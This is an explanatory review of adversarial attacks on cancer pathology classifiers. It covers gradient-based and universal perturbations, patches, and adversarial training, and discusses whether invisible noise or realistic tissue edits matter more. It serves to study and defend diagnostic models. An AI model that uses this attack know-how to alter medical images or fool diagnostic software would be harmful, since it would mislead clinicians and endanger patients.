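# Adversarial changes that add realistic tissue features to pathology images

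## How pathology images are read, and what an attack on them is

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of stained tissue. Many laboratories now scan those slices, and software can classify the scans by whether they show a tumour or by cancer subtype. An adversarial attack on such software is a deliberate change to the image that makes the classifier give a different answer. Some attacks add noise too faint for a person to notice. Others draw or reshape things that belong in tissue, such as cell nuclei and glands, which may also change a pathologist's conclusion. Researchers disagree about which kind matters more, and much of the disagreement is about how laboratories make the images, how people and classifiers read them, and what counts as a wrong answer.

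### From tissue to image

Tissue starts to degenerate soon after it leaves the body. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a laboratory preserves it and prepares it for viewing. A technician soaks the sample in a formaldehyde solution, which links its proteins together and halts the decay. The technician then replaces the water in the sample with paraffin wax, which stiffens it, and cuts it into sections 2 to 5 micrometres thick. Sections this thin are mostly transparent, so the laboratory stains them, routinely with haematoxylin, which turns nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. A picture of tissue with this stain is called an H&E image.

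A scanner then photographs the entire glass slide. This whole-slide image can measure more than 100,000 pixels on each side and exceed 10 gigabytes. At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, 100,000 pixels span 2.5 centimetres of glass.

Slide preparation is partly manual and leaves flaws such as folds, air bubbles and uneven stain. Colours also differ between laboratories and even within one. A pathologist given a bad slide can usually ask for a fresh section from the same wax block, but an algorithm can use only the image it is given.

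Pathologists work from low magnification to high. At 2× or 4× they examine the architecture, or overall arrangement of the tissue, including whether a lesion has a smooth or ragged edge, how densely the cells are packed, and whether some areas have died. At 20× or 40× they inspect single nuclei and look for dividing cells. Mandal, Baker and colleagues, in *The tumour histopathology “glossary” for AI developers*, list features that distinguish normal from malignant tissue. Normal nuclei are mostly small with smooth outlines, while cancer cells tend to have larger, misshapen nuclei with a prominent nucleolus, a round body inside the nucleus. In a healthy colon, the glands are regular and their cells line up around a central channel. Adenocarcinoma, the cancer of gland-forming tissue, also grows in rings around a channel, but its cells are irregular and their nuclei look malignant.

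The meaning of these features depends on context. Dark nuclei, for instance, are a sign of precancerous change in the colon but not in squamous tissue, the flat lining found in skin and the cervix. Dividing cells and dead cells can both be plentiful in benign growths. So if someone adds a few dark nuclei to an image, how much the diagnosis should change depends on the organ and the surrounding tissue.

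### How a classifier scores a slide

A slide of ten billion pixels is too large for a typical network to process at once, so pipelines usually cut it into tiles. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes CLAM, a widely used pipeline of this kind. CLAM finds the tissue on the slide, cuts it into squares of, say, 256 × 256 pixels, and passes each square through a pretrained network that converts it into a much shorter list of numbers, called its features. A slide 100,000 pixels on a side would yield about 150,000 tiles if tissue covered all of it.

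Training data normally carry one label for the whole slide and do not mark where the tumour is. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) treats the slide as a "bag" of tiles. In the basic version of the problem, a bag is positive if at least one of its tiles is positive. Under this rule, an attacker can make a negative slide positive with one convincing tumour tile, but has to alter or remove every tumour tile to make a positive slide negative.

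In practice the classifier does not apply the rule directly. It computes a weighted average of the tile features and classifies the average:

$$z=\sum_{k} a_k h_k,\qquad a_k=\frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)},\qquad s_k=w^{\top}\tanh(V h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ holds the features of tile $k$, and $w$ and $V$ are numbers learned during training. Each tile gets a score $s_k$, and the exponentials turn the scores into attention weights $a_k$ that add up to 1. If a slide had only three tiles, with scores 0, 0 and 3, the weights would be about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the third tile would supply about nine tenths of the slide's summary. "Attention" refers only to this weight. Software can colour each tile by its weight to produce a heatmap, which shows a pathologist which regions counted most, though Ilse and colleagues regard the weights only as a proxy for tile-level scores.

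The scheme is still in use. *ReaMIL* (2026) describes attention pooling as the standard way to combine tiles, and *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026) applies a slightly more elaborate version of the same formula to glioblastoma, a brain cancer. However, the features now often come from a pathology foundation model, which is a large network. Its developers pretrain it on many slides, and other groups reuse it unchanged for their own tasks.

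Researchers often grade these classifiers by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Lu and colleagues reached 0.953 in detecting breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes.

### An attack as an optimisation problem

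Write $x$ for the image, as a list of pixel values, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. An attack leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

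The change $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation, and $\varepsilon$ limits its size. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021) uses this setup for its attacks on H&E tiles of breast tissue.

There are several ways to measure the size of $\delta$, and they constrain an attack differently. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Attack strength usually means a limit $\varepsilon$ on this norm, and it must be given with the pixel scale because an $\varepsilon$ of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 is about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it restricts the total change but not how the attack distributes that change across pixels.

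*Transfer Learning using Denoising Auto-Encoders for Cellular-Level Annotation of Tumor* (Strauss and Kenyon, 2021) describes attacks on colour tiles of 512 × 512 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. The perturbations were held to an L2 norm of 25, while the tiles had a norm of around 500. A perturbation with a norm of 25 could change every colour value in a tile by 0.028 (about 7 steps out of 255), or it could turn a black square 14 pixels wide completely white. An L∞ limit of 0.028 would allow the first change but not the second. Any L∞ limit tight enough to keep noise invisible also rules out painting a dark new nucleus onto a pale background, so the most common definition of an attack excludes obvious tissue edits.

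The simplest way to look for a good $\delta$ is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose a little. The method keeps only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

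$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps can matter by starting with a classifier that multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, the attack shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$, because all the changes push it the same way. Random noise of the same strength pushes both ways and mostly cancels, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of $n$. For a colour tile of 256 × 256 pixels, $n$ is 196,608, which makes the effect of noise roughly 440 times weaker than that of the attack if the weights are similar in size. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the explanation to apply, and took the success of such a crude method as evidence.

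Projected gradient descent repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ is the projection: under an L∞ limit, it pulls any pixel value that has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. Each round recomputes the gradient at the current image, so the attack can follow the curves of the loss that a single step would miss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses bunched closely together. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. Their images were handwritten digits and small photographs, so for tissue this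 is an extrapolation, but pathology researchers have largely adopted the method anyway.

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it, except perhaps its answers to queries. A black-box attacker can use those answers to estimate how to change the image, or can build the perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the real target. Foundation models make the second route more plausible. *ReaMIL* takes its features from the foundation model UNI2-h. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) optimised a single faint noise pattern on that same model, then tried it, unaltered, on others whose parameters they had not used (*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic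 perturbations*).

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training procedure. In adversarial training, the classifier's parameters solve a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack described above. The outer minimum adjusts $\theta$ to keep the average loss low even on attacked images. In practice, one attacks each batch of training images and trains on the result with the original labels. NIST counts this among the few defences that have held up, though it usually reduces accuracy on clean images. The formula does not guarantee robustness to perturbations outside the limit. It also uses the same label $y$ for $x$ and $x+\delta$, which is hard to dispute when $\delta$ is invisible but needs justification when $\delta$ is a new gland.

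### Size and form

These formulas limit the size of a perturbation but include nothing about nuclei or glands, so the optimisation determines what the perturbation looks like. We therefore need separate terms for a perturbation's size, which determines whether a viewer can see it, and its form, which is whether it looks like recognisable tissue structure or something else.

Strauss and Kenyon provide the cleanest illustration that the two can come apart. They attacked two tumour detectors with perturbations of equal L2 norm, both generally too faint to see in the finished image. Viewed on its own, the perturbation for one detector was a diffuse pattern that resembled nothing, while the perturbation for the other showed traces of cells. (They built the two perturbations by different procedures, so the detectors may not be the whole reason.)

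The size of an adversarial change can also vary while its form stays the same. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, raised the attack strength step by step, and the noise became visible but did not look like tissue. Another visible attack is the adversarial patch, which confines the change to a small region but does not limit its strength there. Kumar, Sharma and Narayan, in *Attacking CNNs in Histopathology with SNAP*, report that ordinary patches tend to look suspicious to a human viewer. They therefore split their patch into many cell-shaped pieces and used only colours already in the image.

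| | No recognisable tissue structure | Recognisable tissue structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Too faint to see** | Faint pixel noise, as in Foote and colleagues | Faint traces of cells, as in Strauss and Kenyon |
| **Large enough to see** | Strong pixel noise, as in Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues; ordinary adversarial patches | Added or reshaped nuclei and glands; cell-shaped patches, as in Kumar and colleagues |

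Viewers may not recognize a change as tampering even when it is large enough to see. For example, they may see an added nucleus and take it for a real one.

### Image label and patient label

That possibility makes $y$, which has so far stood for "the correct label", ambiguous. For an altered pathology image, $y$ could mean either of two labels. The image label is what a competent pathologist would conclude from the altered image. The patient label is what is true of the tissue taken from the patient, whatever the image shows.

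What a slide shows can differ from the patient's diagnosis even without an attacker. Dammak and colleagues point out that a slide may contain no tumour even though the patient has cancer, because the diagnosis came from a different block of tissue. They advise developers to take labels from the specific slide or block rather than from the patient's overall diagnosis.

An edit can deliberately make the image label differ from the patient label. Suppose someone adds a cluster of large, irregular nuclei to the whole-slide image of a cancer-free lymph node, and the cluster is convincing enough that a competent pathologist would diagnose a metastasis. The image label changes from negative to positive, but the patient label stays negative because the node in the wax block has not changed, and a fresh section from it would show no tumour. A classifier that answers "metastasis" therefore matches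 the image label but not the patient label.

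## Perturbations that take the shape of cells

The attacks described above are designed only to raise a classifier's loss, but the perturbations they produce sometimes look like tissue. Researchers have seen this with a tumour detector built on a sparse code and with adversarially trained networks. The sparse-code result comes from real pathology slides but is hard to interpret. The effect of adversarial training is much better understood, though mostly from photographs of animals.

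### Two tumour detectors

Strauss and Kenyon, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, wanted to know whether tumour detectors use the same criteria as pathologists. They reasoned that if a change too faint to notice alters a detector's output, the detector must rely on something a pathologist does not. To see what that was, they set out to fool a detector, amplify the perturbation and look at it.

Their slides came from Camelyon16, a public set of 399 H&E whole-slide images of lymph nodes, 159 of which contain tumour that pathologists had outlined. They cut the slides into tiles 512 pixels wide and trained two detectors. Each starts with an autoencoder, a network that converts an image into an internal code and rebuilds the image from it. A small second network computes a tumour probability from the code for every region of 4 × 4 pixels, an area smaller than a cell.

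The autoencoders work differently. For the denoising one, Strauss and Kenyon added random noise to each tile and trained the network to return the clean version. Its code has 589,824 numbers for a tile of 786,432 colour values, so it compresses the image by a quarter. The sparse one describes a tile as a sum of small patterns from a learned dictionary:

$$x\approx\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a colour pattern of 24 × 24 pixels at some position in the tile, and $a_i$ is its strength. A code is sparse if nearly all the strengths are zero, and here about 99% were. Strauss and Kenyon trained their dictionary only on tiles without tumour. It had 512 patterns, many of which looked like cells or soft blobs. *Sparse coding of pathology slides compared to transfer learning*, an earlier paper that Kenyon co-wrote, shows a dictionary of the same size learned from both tumour and non-tumour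 regions.

They scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged regions that are tumour, and recall is the share of tumour regions that the detector flags. The area combines the two over all thresholds. A model with no information scored 27%.

| | Denoising detector | Sparse detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tiles | 97% | 94% |
| Random noise of the same size | Almost no change | Almost no change |
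| Attack on the denoising detector | 69% | 4% drop |
| Attack on the sparse detector | 6% drop | 65% |

The perturbations in both attacks had an L2 norm of 25, which, as calculated earlier, is a change of about 7 grey levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the tile.

The perturbation for the sparse detector contained the faint traces of cells, and the perturbation for the denoising detector contained the diffuse pattern. Strauss and Kenyon do not say whether the traces resembled tumour cells or normal ones, and they do not report any new nuclei.

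No pathologist took part in the test. Strauss and Kenyon argue that the perturbations were too faint to change a pathologist's diagnosis, which is plausible but untested. The description of the traces as cell-like is also theirs.

### What produced the traces

The two attacks differed in method as well as in target, so their results don't establish that the sparse detector responds to cells and the denoising detector does not.

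Against the denoising detector, Strauss and Kenyon changed the pixels directly, with 100 steps of the fast gradient sign method. They could not easily do this to the sparse detector, because computing a sparse code means solving an optimisation problem for each image, and the gradient does not pass through that in the usual way. So they attacked the code. They computed how the detector's output would respond to each strength $a_i$, adjusted only the strengths that were not zero, and repeated this 100 times. Then they rebuilt the image and subtracted the original reconstruction. The resulting perturbation has the form

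$$\delta=\sum_{i:\,a_i\neq 0}\Delta a_i\,\phi_i$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is a mixture of dictionary patterns that were already active in the tile, whatever values the changes $\Delta a_i$ take. So if the dictionary contains cell-like patterns and the tile contains cells, the perturbation will probably look a bit like cells. Random changes to the same strengths might well look like cells too, and would have been a useful control.

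Strauss and Kenyon acknowledge that the two kinds of perturbation "exist in two separate domains" and are hard to compare. They point out that the sign method discards the size of each gradient entry, which helps explain the featureless result. They add that restricting the sparse attack to active patterns probably kept it closer to natural images.

The formula also means that this attack can darken or fade an existing nucleus but cannot place one on an empty background, so "reshaded cells" would describe the traces better than "added cells". The attack's patterns came from tissue without tumour, so they included no ready-made tumour cells, although combinations of patterns could perhaps approximate them.

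The cross-tests are another reason for caution. If the traces had made the tissue look more or less malignant in some general way, the denoising detector should have responded to them, since it was very good at finding tumour on this slide. It lost only 6%. (A faint change towards malignancy might be too weak to matter to a second detector, so this is suggestive at best.)

Strauss and Kenyon nonetheless call the sparse detector more robust because the features that fooled it were more meaningful to a human. It was no more robust in terms of accuracy, which the attacks lowered by 28 and 29 percentage points in the two detectors. Strauss and Kenyon did not attack the sparse detector's pixels directly, so faint noise might fool it just as well.

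Strauss and Kenyon's reading has some independent support from Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), who studied the geometry of networks in which units inhibit their neighbours in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*. The images that produce the same response in one unit form a surface, and the most efficient attack leaves it at a right angle. Inhibition bends this surface so that the right-angle direction tends to point towards the pattern the unit responds to. Sparse coding could therefore give attacks a recognisable form even without the restriction to active patterns. The two detectors also had first-layer patterns of different sizes, 8 × 8 pixels in the denoising detector and 24 × 24 in the other. Strauss and Kenyon suspect that the small, random-looking patterns made the denoising detector more susceptible to meaningless perturbations.

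Attacking both detectors in the same way would separate these explanations. The denoising detector also has a code that one could alter and turn back into an image. For the sparse detector, one could estimate a pixel-level attack from its outputs for many slightly altered tiles. If cell-like traces appeared whenever the attack altered the code, the attack method would be responsible.

The numbers come from a single held-out slide. Its regions share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so even thousands of them would not be independent tests. *Comparing Sparse and Deep Neural Network(NN)s*, a conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the experiment, mentions several held-out slides and reports the same contrast between random and cell-like patterns. But it used the same two attack methods, so it has the same confound.

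### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can run the same attack, at the same size, on networks that differ only in how they were trained. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this comparison for handwritten digits and photographs. Attacks on a standard network produced what looked like noisy copies of the original images, while attacks on an adversarially trained network added features of another class, and the results could often pass for members of that class.

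However, these changes are large. For their animal photographs, they trained the model against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1, then allowed the attack a norm of 40. They acknowledge that changes this large can alter what an image actually shows.

But size alone does not explain the effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people adversarially altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had an L2 norm of 30 on images of 150,528 values, which is about 20 grey levels per value and nearly three times the figure for the Los Alamos tiles. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of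 the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network had hardly any effect.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the difference to the features a network relies on. For them a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation allowed:

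$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Standard training rewards both kinds equally.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features carry real information. They took small photographs in ten classes and perturbed each one faintly until a standard network assigned it to a different, chosen class. They then relabelled the photographs with the chosen classes, which looked wrong to people, and trained a new network on them. Guessing would classify 10% of unaltered test photographs correctly. The new network classified 63.3% correctly when the chosen classes were random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule that made the visible features misleading.

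*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers the partly different explanation that the faint perturbations contain features a person could identify. If so, a perturbation that looks like noise may still have structure, and the diffuse pattern from the denoising detector might too.

An example with invented numbers shows why adversarial training changes the form of an attack. Suppose two measurements describe a tile. One is the size and darkness of its nuclei, and the other is the strength of a faint stain texture that happens to accompany tumour. Suppose also that each measures the strength of a separate pixel pattern, so that an L2 limit applies to both together.

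| | Mean in tumour | Mean in normal tissue | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclei | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Texture | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Either measurement alone gives the right answer 97.7% of the time, because each mean lies two standard deviations from zero. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which is 4 for nuclei and 40 for texture. It predicts "tumour" if the weighted sum is positive, and is right 99.8% of the time.

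The most efficient L2 attack changes each measurement in proportion to its weight. A typical tumour tile, with nuclei at 1 and texture at 0.1, has a weighted total of 8. The attack brings this to zero by lowering nuclei by only 0.02 and texture by 0.20. The nuclei look the same, but any further change in that direction makes the classifier label the tile "normal".

Now train against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. An attack of that size can push the texture of a typical tumour tile from 0.1 down to −0.4, so texture is non-robust. It can only push nuclei from 1 to 0.5, which still points to tumour. The linear classifier with the best accuracy under attack has weights

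$$w_i\propto\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2+c}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean for tumour, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation and $c$ grows with the training limit. Here $c$ is about 0.24, which swamps the tiny variance of the texture and leaves nuclei with about five times its weight. To bring the same tile to the boundary, an attack must lower texture by 0.20, as before, but nuclei by 0.98. The perturbation now consists mostly of a change to nuclei, and it is about five times larger.

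The robust classifier is less accurate than the standard one on clean tiles, at 97.9% compared with 99.8%. Under attacks of norm 0.5, it is right about 85% of the time, while the standard classifier is almost never right.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. Adversarial training increases the learned variances without changing the learned means, and this can turn the classifier's gradient towards the line between the two class means. Moving along that line changes a typical image of one class into a typical image of the other.

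Real images have far more than two features, which helps to explain why attacks on standard networks look like noise. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features each correlate very slightly with it. If there are 10,000 weak features, each shifted towards the label by 0.03 standard deviations, their average gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. An attack that shifts each one by 0.06 in the opposite direction reverses all of these correlations, but it has to change thousands of patterns that mean nothing to a viewer. Adversarial training makes a linear classifier use the strong feature instead, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

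*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to this model. It reduces the weak features to one and argues that moving that feature from a value typical of one class to a value typical of the other does not produce a proper adversarial example. The objection has some force for tissue, because once an attack pushes the nuclei in the example above well past zero, they are what one would expect in normal tissue, and "normal" starts to look like a reasonable label for the altered image.

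The effect appears with more than one training method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions on many noisy copies of an image. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports class-like features even in networks that were trained against only very small perturbations and were not especially robust. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) makes use of the effect, steering images towards a chosen class with the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier.

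That paper also cites a 2021 finding by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. A noisy-looking gradient is therefore weak evidence about what a standard classifier relies on, which weakens the inference Strauss and Kenyon wanted to draw from how their perturbations looked.

### Evidence from medical images

The best evidence from experts comes from radiology. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) trained networks on chest X-rays, knee MRI and lung CT, then mapped the gradient of the loss at each pixel. Six radiologists rated the maps for 100 images of each type on a scale from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points to the disease clearly and unambiguously).

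| | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The network in the last column had separate layers for rescaling its internal values on clean and attacked images. These layers accounted for nearly all the improvement on knee MRI. Han and colleagues also tested whether training with random noise would have the same effect as adversarial training. One radiologist rated the maps from noise-trained X-ray networks 1.14 and 1.35, depending on the strength of the noise, and those from an adversarially trained network 2.14. Noise seems to account for only part of the gain.

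Even the best average, 2.69, falls between a "doubtful" and a "definite partial" correlation on the rating scale. More importantly, the radiologists rated gradient maps and never saw an attacked image. A map can highlight the right part of a lung without the altered lung looking diseased. Also, none of the images showed stained tissue.

There is less evidence for stained tissue. *MorphGen* (2025) describes a cancer classifier whose training emphasises tissue morphology. The classifier stayed more accurate than all the comparison classifiers under projected gradient descent attacks at three increasing strengths. That fits the idea that relying on nuclei and glands makes a classifier harder to fool with faint noise, but we can't tell from accuracy figures what the perturbations looked like.

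Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) come closer in *L-WISE*. They adversarially trained a network on photographs and then on tiles of benign and precancerous colon polyps. They used its gradients to make each tile a stronger example of its correct class. The same procedure aimed at the wrong class would be an ordinary attack. The changes had an L2 norm of at most 8, about 5 grey levels per value, so they were even fainter than the Los Alamos ones.

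Novices recruited online learned to tell the polyps apart, either from ordinary tiles or from a course that began with easy, strengthened tiles. On unaltered test tiles, the first group got about 64% right and the second about 68%. The gain is statistically significant but small. The course both selected easier tiles and altered them, and Talbot and colleagues tested the alterations alone only for moths and skin lesions, where they helped. The perturbations may have strengthened real diagnostic features in the polyp tiles, but the selection of easier tiles could also explain the gain.

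The network's score for the correct class tended to be higher on tiles where agreement among seven pathologists was higher, so its criteria seem to overlap somewhat with theirs. When Talbot and colleagues trained the network against perturbations with a norm of 3, the level that worked best for photographs of animals, it could not learn the polyp task, and they had to reduce the norm to 1. The classes in pathology may be too similar for stronger training, which would limit how far the results from photographs apply to pathology.

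Talbot and colleagues think their method both exaggerates features that are already present and invents new ones. In one photograph of an antelope, something like a whole second antelope appeared in the foreground. Such an addition is easy to spot in a photograph, but a novice would have much more trouble telling an exaggerated gland from an invented one on a polyp tile.

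## The view that invisible noise is the main danger

Invisible noise causes a clearer error than an exaggerated gland does, because people can disagree about whether the gland should change the diagnosis. Suppose an attacker adds faint noise to a tile of breast tumour and the classifier switches to "normal". A pathologist would still call the altered tile "tumour". Neither the image label nor the patient label has changed, so the classifier is wrong by either standard.

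This is the best argument for treating invisible noise as the main danger, but there are two others. Strauss and Kenyon point out that the classifier must rely on something a pathologist does not. Also, nobody would think to question the image, since the noise can't be seen. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues called attacks near the threshold of human perception "potentially of low practical relevance" and wanted developers to focus on attacks far below it.

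All of this assumes that the noise does not affect how pathologists read the images, and few of the studies tested this.

### A breast tumour classifier and one pathologist

Foote and colleagues tested this by training a small convolutional network, which passes learned filters across an image, on 2,035 tiles of breast tissue. A tile counted as positive if it held at least five tumour cells and as negative if it held none. The network reached an AUROC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 89%, which would normally be considered good.

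They then attacked tiles one at a time with projected gradient descent. Every attack succeeded, even when no pixel value could change by more than half a grey level on a 0 to 255 scale. Image files store whole grey levels, so half a level is the smallest change that can survive rounding. The attacks also worked when they could alter only 20% of the pixels.

Foote and colleagues also optimised a single pattern on the tumour tiles in their training set and added it, unchanged, to new ones. The pattern made the classifier misclassify 319 of the 376 test tiles it had previously got right, or 85%. They saw no structural changes or artefacts in the altered tiles, though they give no figure for the pattern's strength. They only built a pattern that makes the classifier miss tumours, not one that causes the opposite error.

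The human test used 20 tumour tiles that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. A pathologist who did not know the labels judged the originals and the attacked copies in two sets.

| Tiles labelled "tumour", out of 20 | Originals | Attacked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 20 | 0 |
| Pathologist, first set | 17 | 18 |
| Pathologist, second set | 18 | 18 |

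This striking contrast comes from one pathologist reading 20 tiles. If the attack changed one reading in ten, a pathologist would still read all 20 tiles without a change about 12% of the time. All 20 tiles contained tumour, so a pathologist inclined to answer "tumour" would also do well. The totals are consistent with the noise having no effect on human readers, and they rule out a collapse like the classifier's but not a small effect.

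### Cues that pathologists do not use

Foote and colleagues concluded that a classifier this fragile "fails in nonhuman ways". They also examined saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. The maps highlighted tumour cells on clean tiles, but highlighted other areas after an attack made the classifier miss a tumour. A map that highlights tumour cells on a clean tile is therefore poor evidence that the classifier will still rely on those cells when the tile is altered.

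*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites attacks on cancer scans at ε = 0.004 that cut accuracy to 25.6% for CT and 6.4% for MRI. It similarly infers that the models rely heavily on fine patterns that clinicians cannot see.

This inference is incomplete, because a classifier can be sensitive to a pattern without having learned anything useful from it. Its output might change steeply in directions in which real tissue never varies, because training did not prevent this. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment showed that the faint patterns in small photographs do carry information about the class. Repeating the experiment on stained tissue would be the most direct test of whether the same is true there.

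There is good evidence that pathology models pick up cues unrelated to disease. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in a model's feature space. Virchow2 was the only model in which those neighbours shared the image's cancer type more often than its hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the features of seven foundation models identify the exact slide a prostate tile came from with 81 to 90% accuracy. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in all 20 models it covers. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in that work, says that corrections after training reduce hospital-driven errors but do not eliminate them.

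These cues can affect diagnoses. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, trained slide classifiers on data in which diagnosis and hospital were correlated to different degrees, and found that hospital information affected the slide-level predictions. If most of the tumour slides come from one hospital, a classifier can learn to treat that hospital's stain as a sign of tumour, which helps in training but leads to errors on slides from other sources.

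So classifiers use features that pathologists ignore. But a pathologist can often see that one hospital's slides are pinker than another's, and discounts the difference. None of these results shows that adversarial noise works by imitating the look of a particular hospital's slides.

### Kidney and stomach cancer

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues classified patients rather than single tiles. They trained classifiers on slides from 897 patients to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer, then tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. They also had classifiers separate two subtypes of stomach cancer. Each classifier scored 100 random tiles per slide and averaged the scores.

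They compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and computes how each square relates to the others. Projected gradient descent gave these AUROCs:

| | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kidney** | | | | |
| Convolutional | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
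| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| **Stomach** | | | | |
| Convolutional | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Transformer, adversarially trained | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that the attacked classifier ranked every pair of stomach cancers the wrong way round.

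Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that transformers are "inherently robust" and that pathology products should use them. Without special training, transformers did hold up much better than convolutional networks. A larger convolutional network, pretrained on more data, was about as easy to fool as the original one, so size and extra data alone don't explain the difference. But on the kidney task, the adversarially trained convolutional network beat both transformers at the highest of these strengths, with 0.932 against 0.906 and 0.827. In that comparison, the training mattered more than the architecture. Separate normalisation layers, which had helped a lot in Han and colleagues' radiology work, did not help here.

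The perturbation strengths in the table are tiny. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, but if it ran from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0015 is 0.38 of a grey level. The other common scales would make it even smaller. Saving the attacked tile as an ordinary image file rounds each value to the nearest whole level, which would erase the perturbation. An attacker would have to change the pixel values in the software after it had opened the file. These results are therefore better evidence of how sensitive the classifiers are than of what someone could do to a stored slide.

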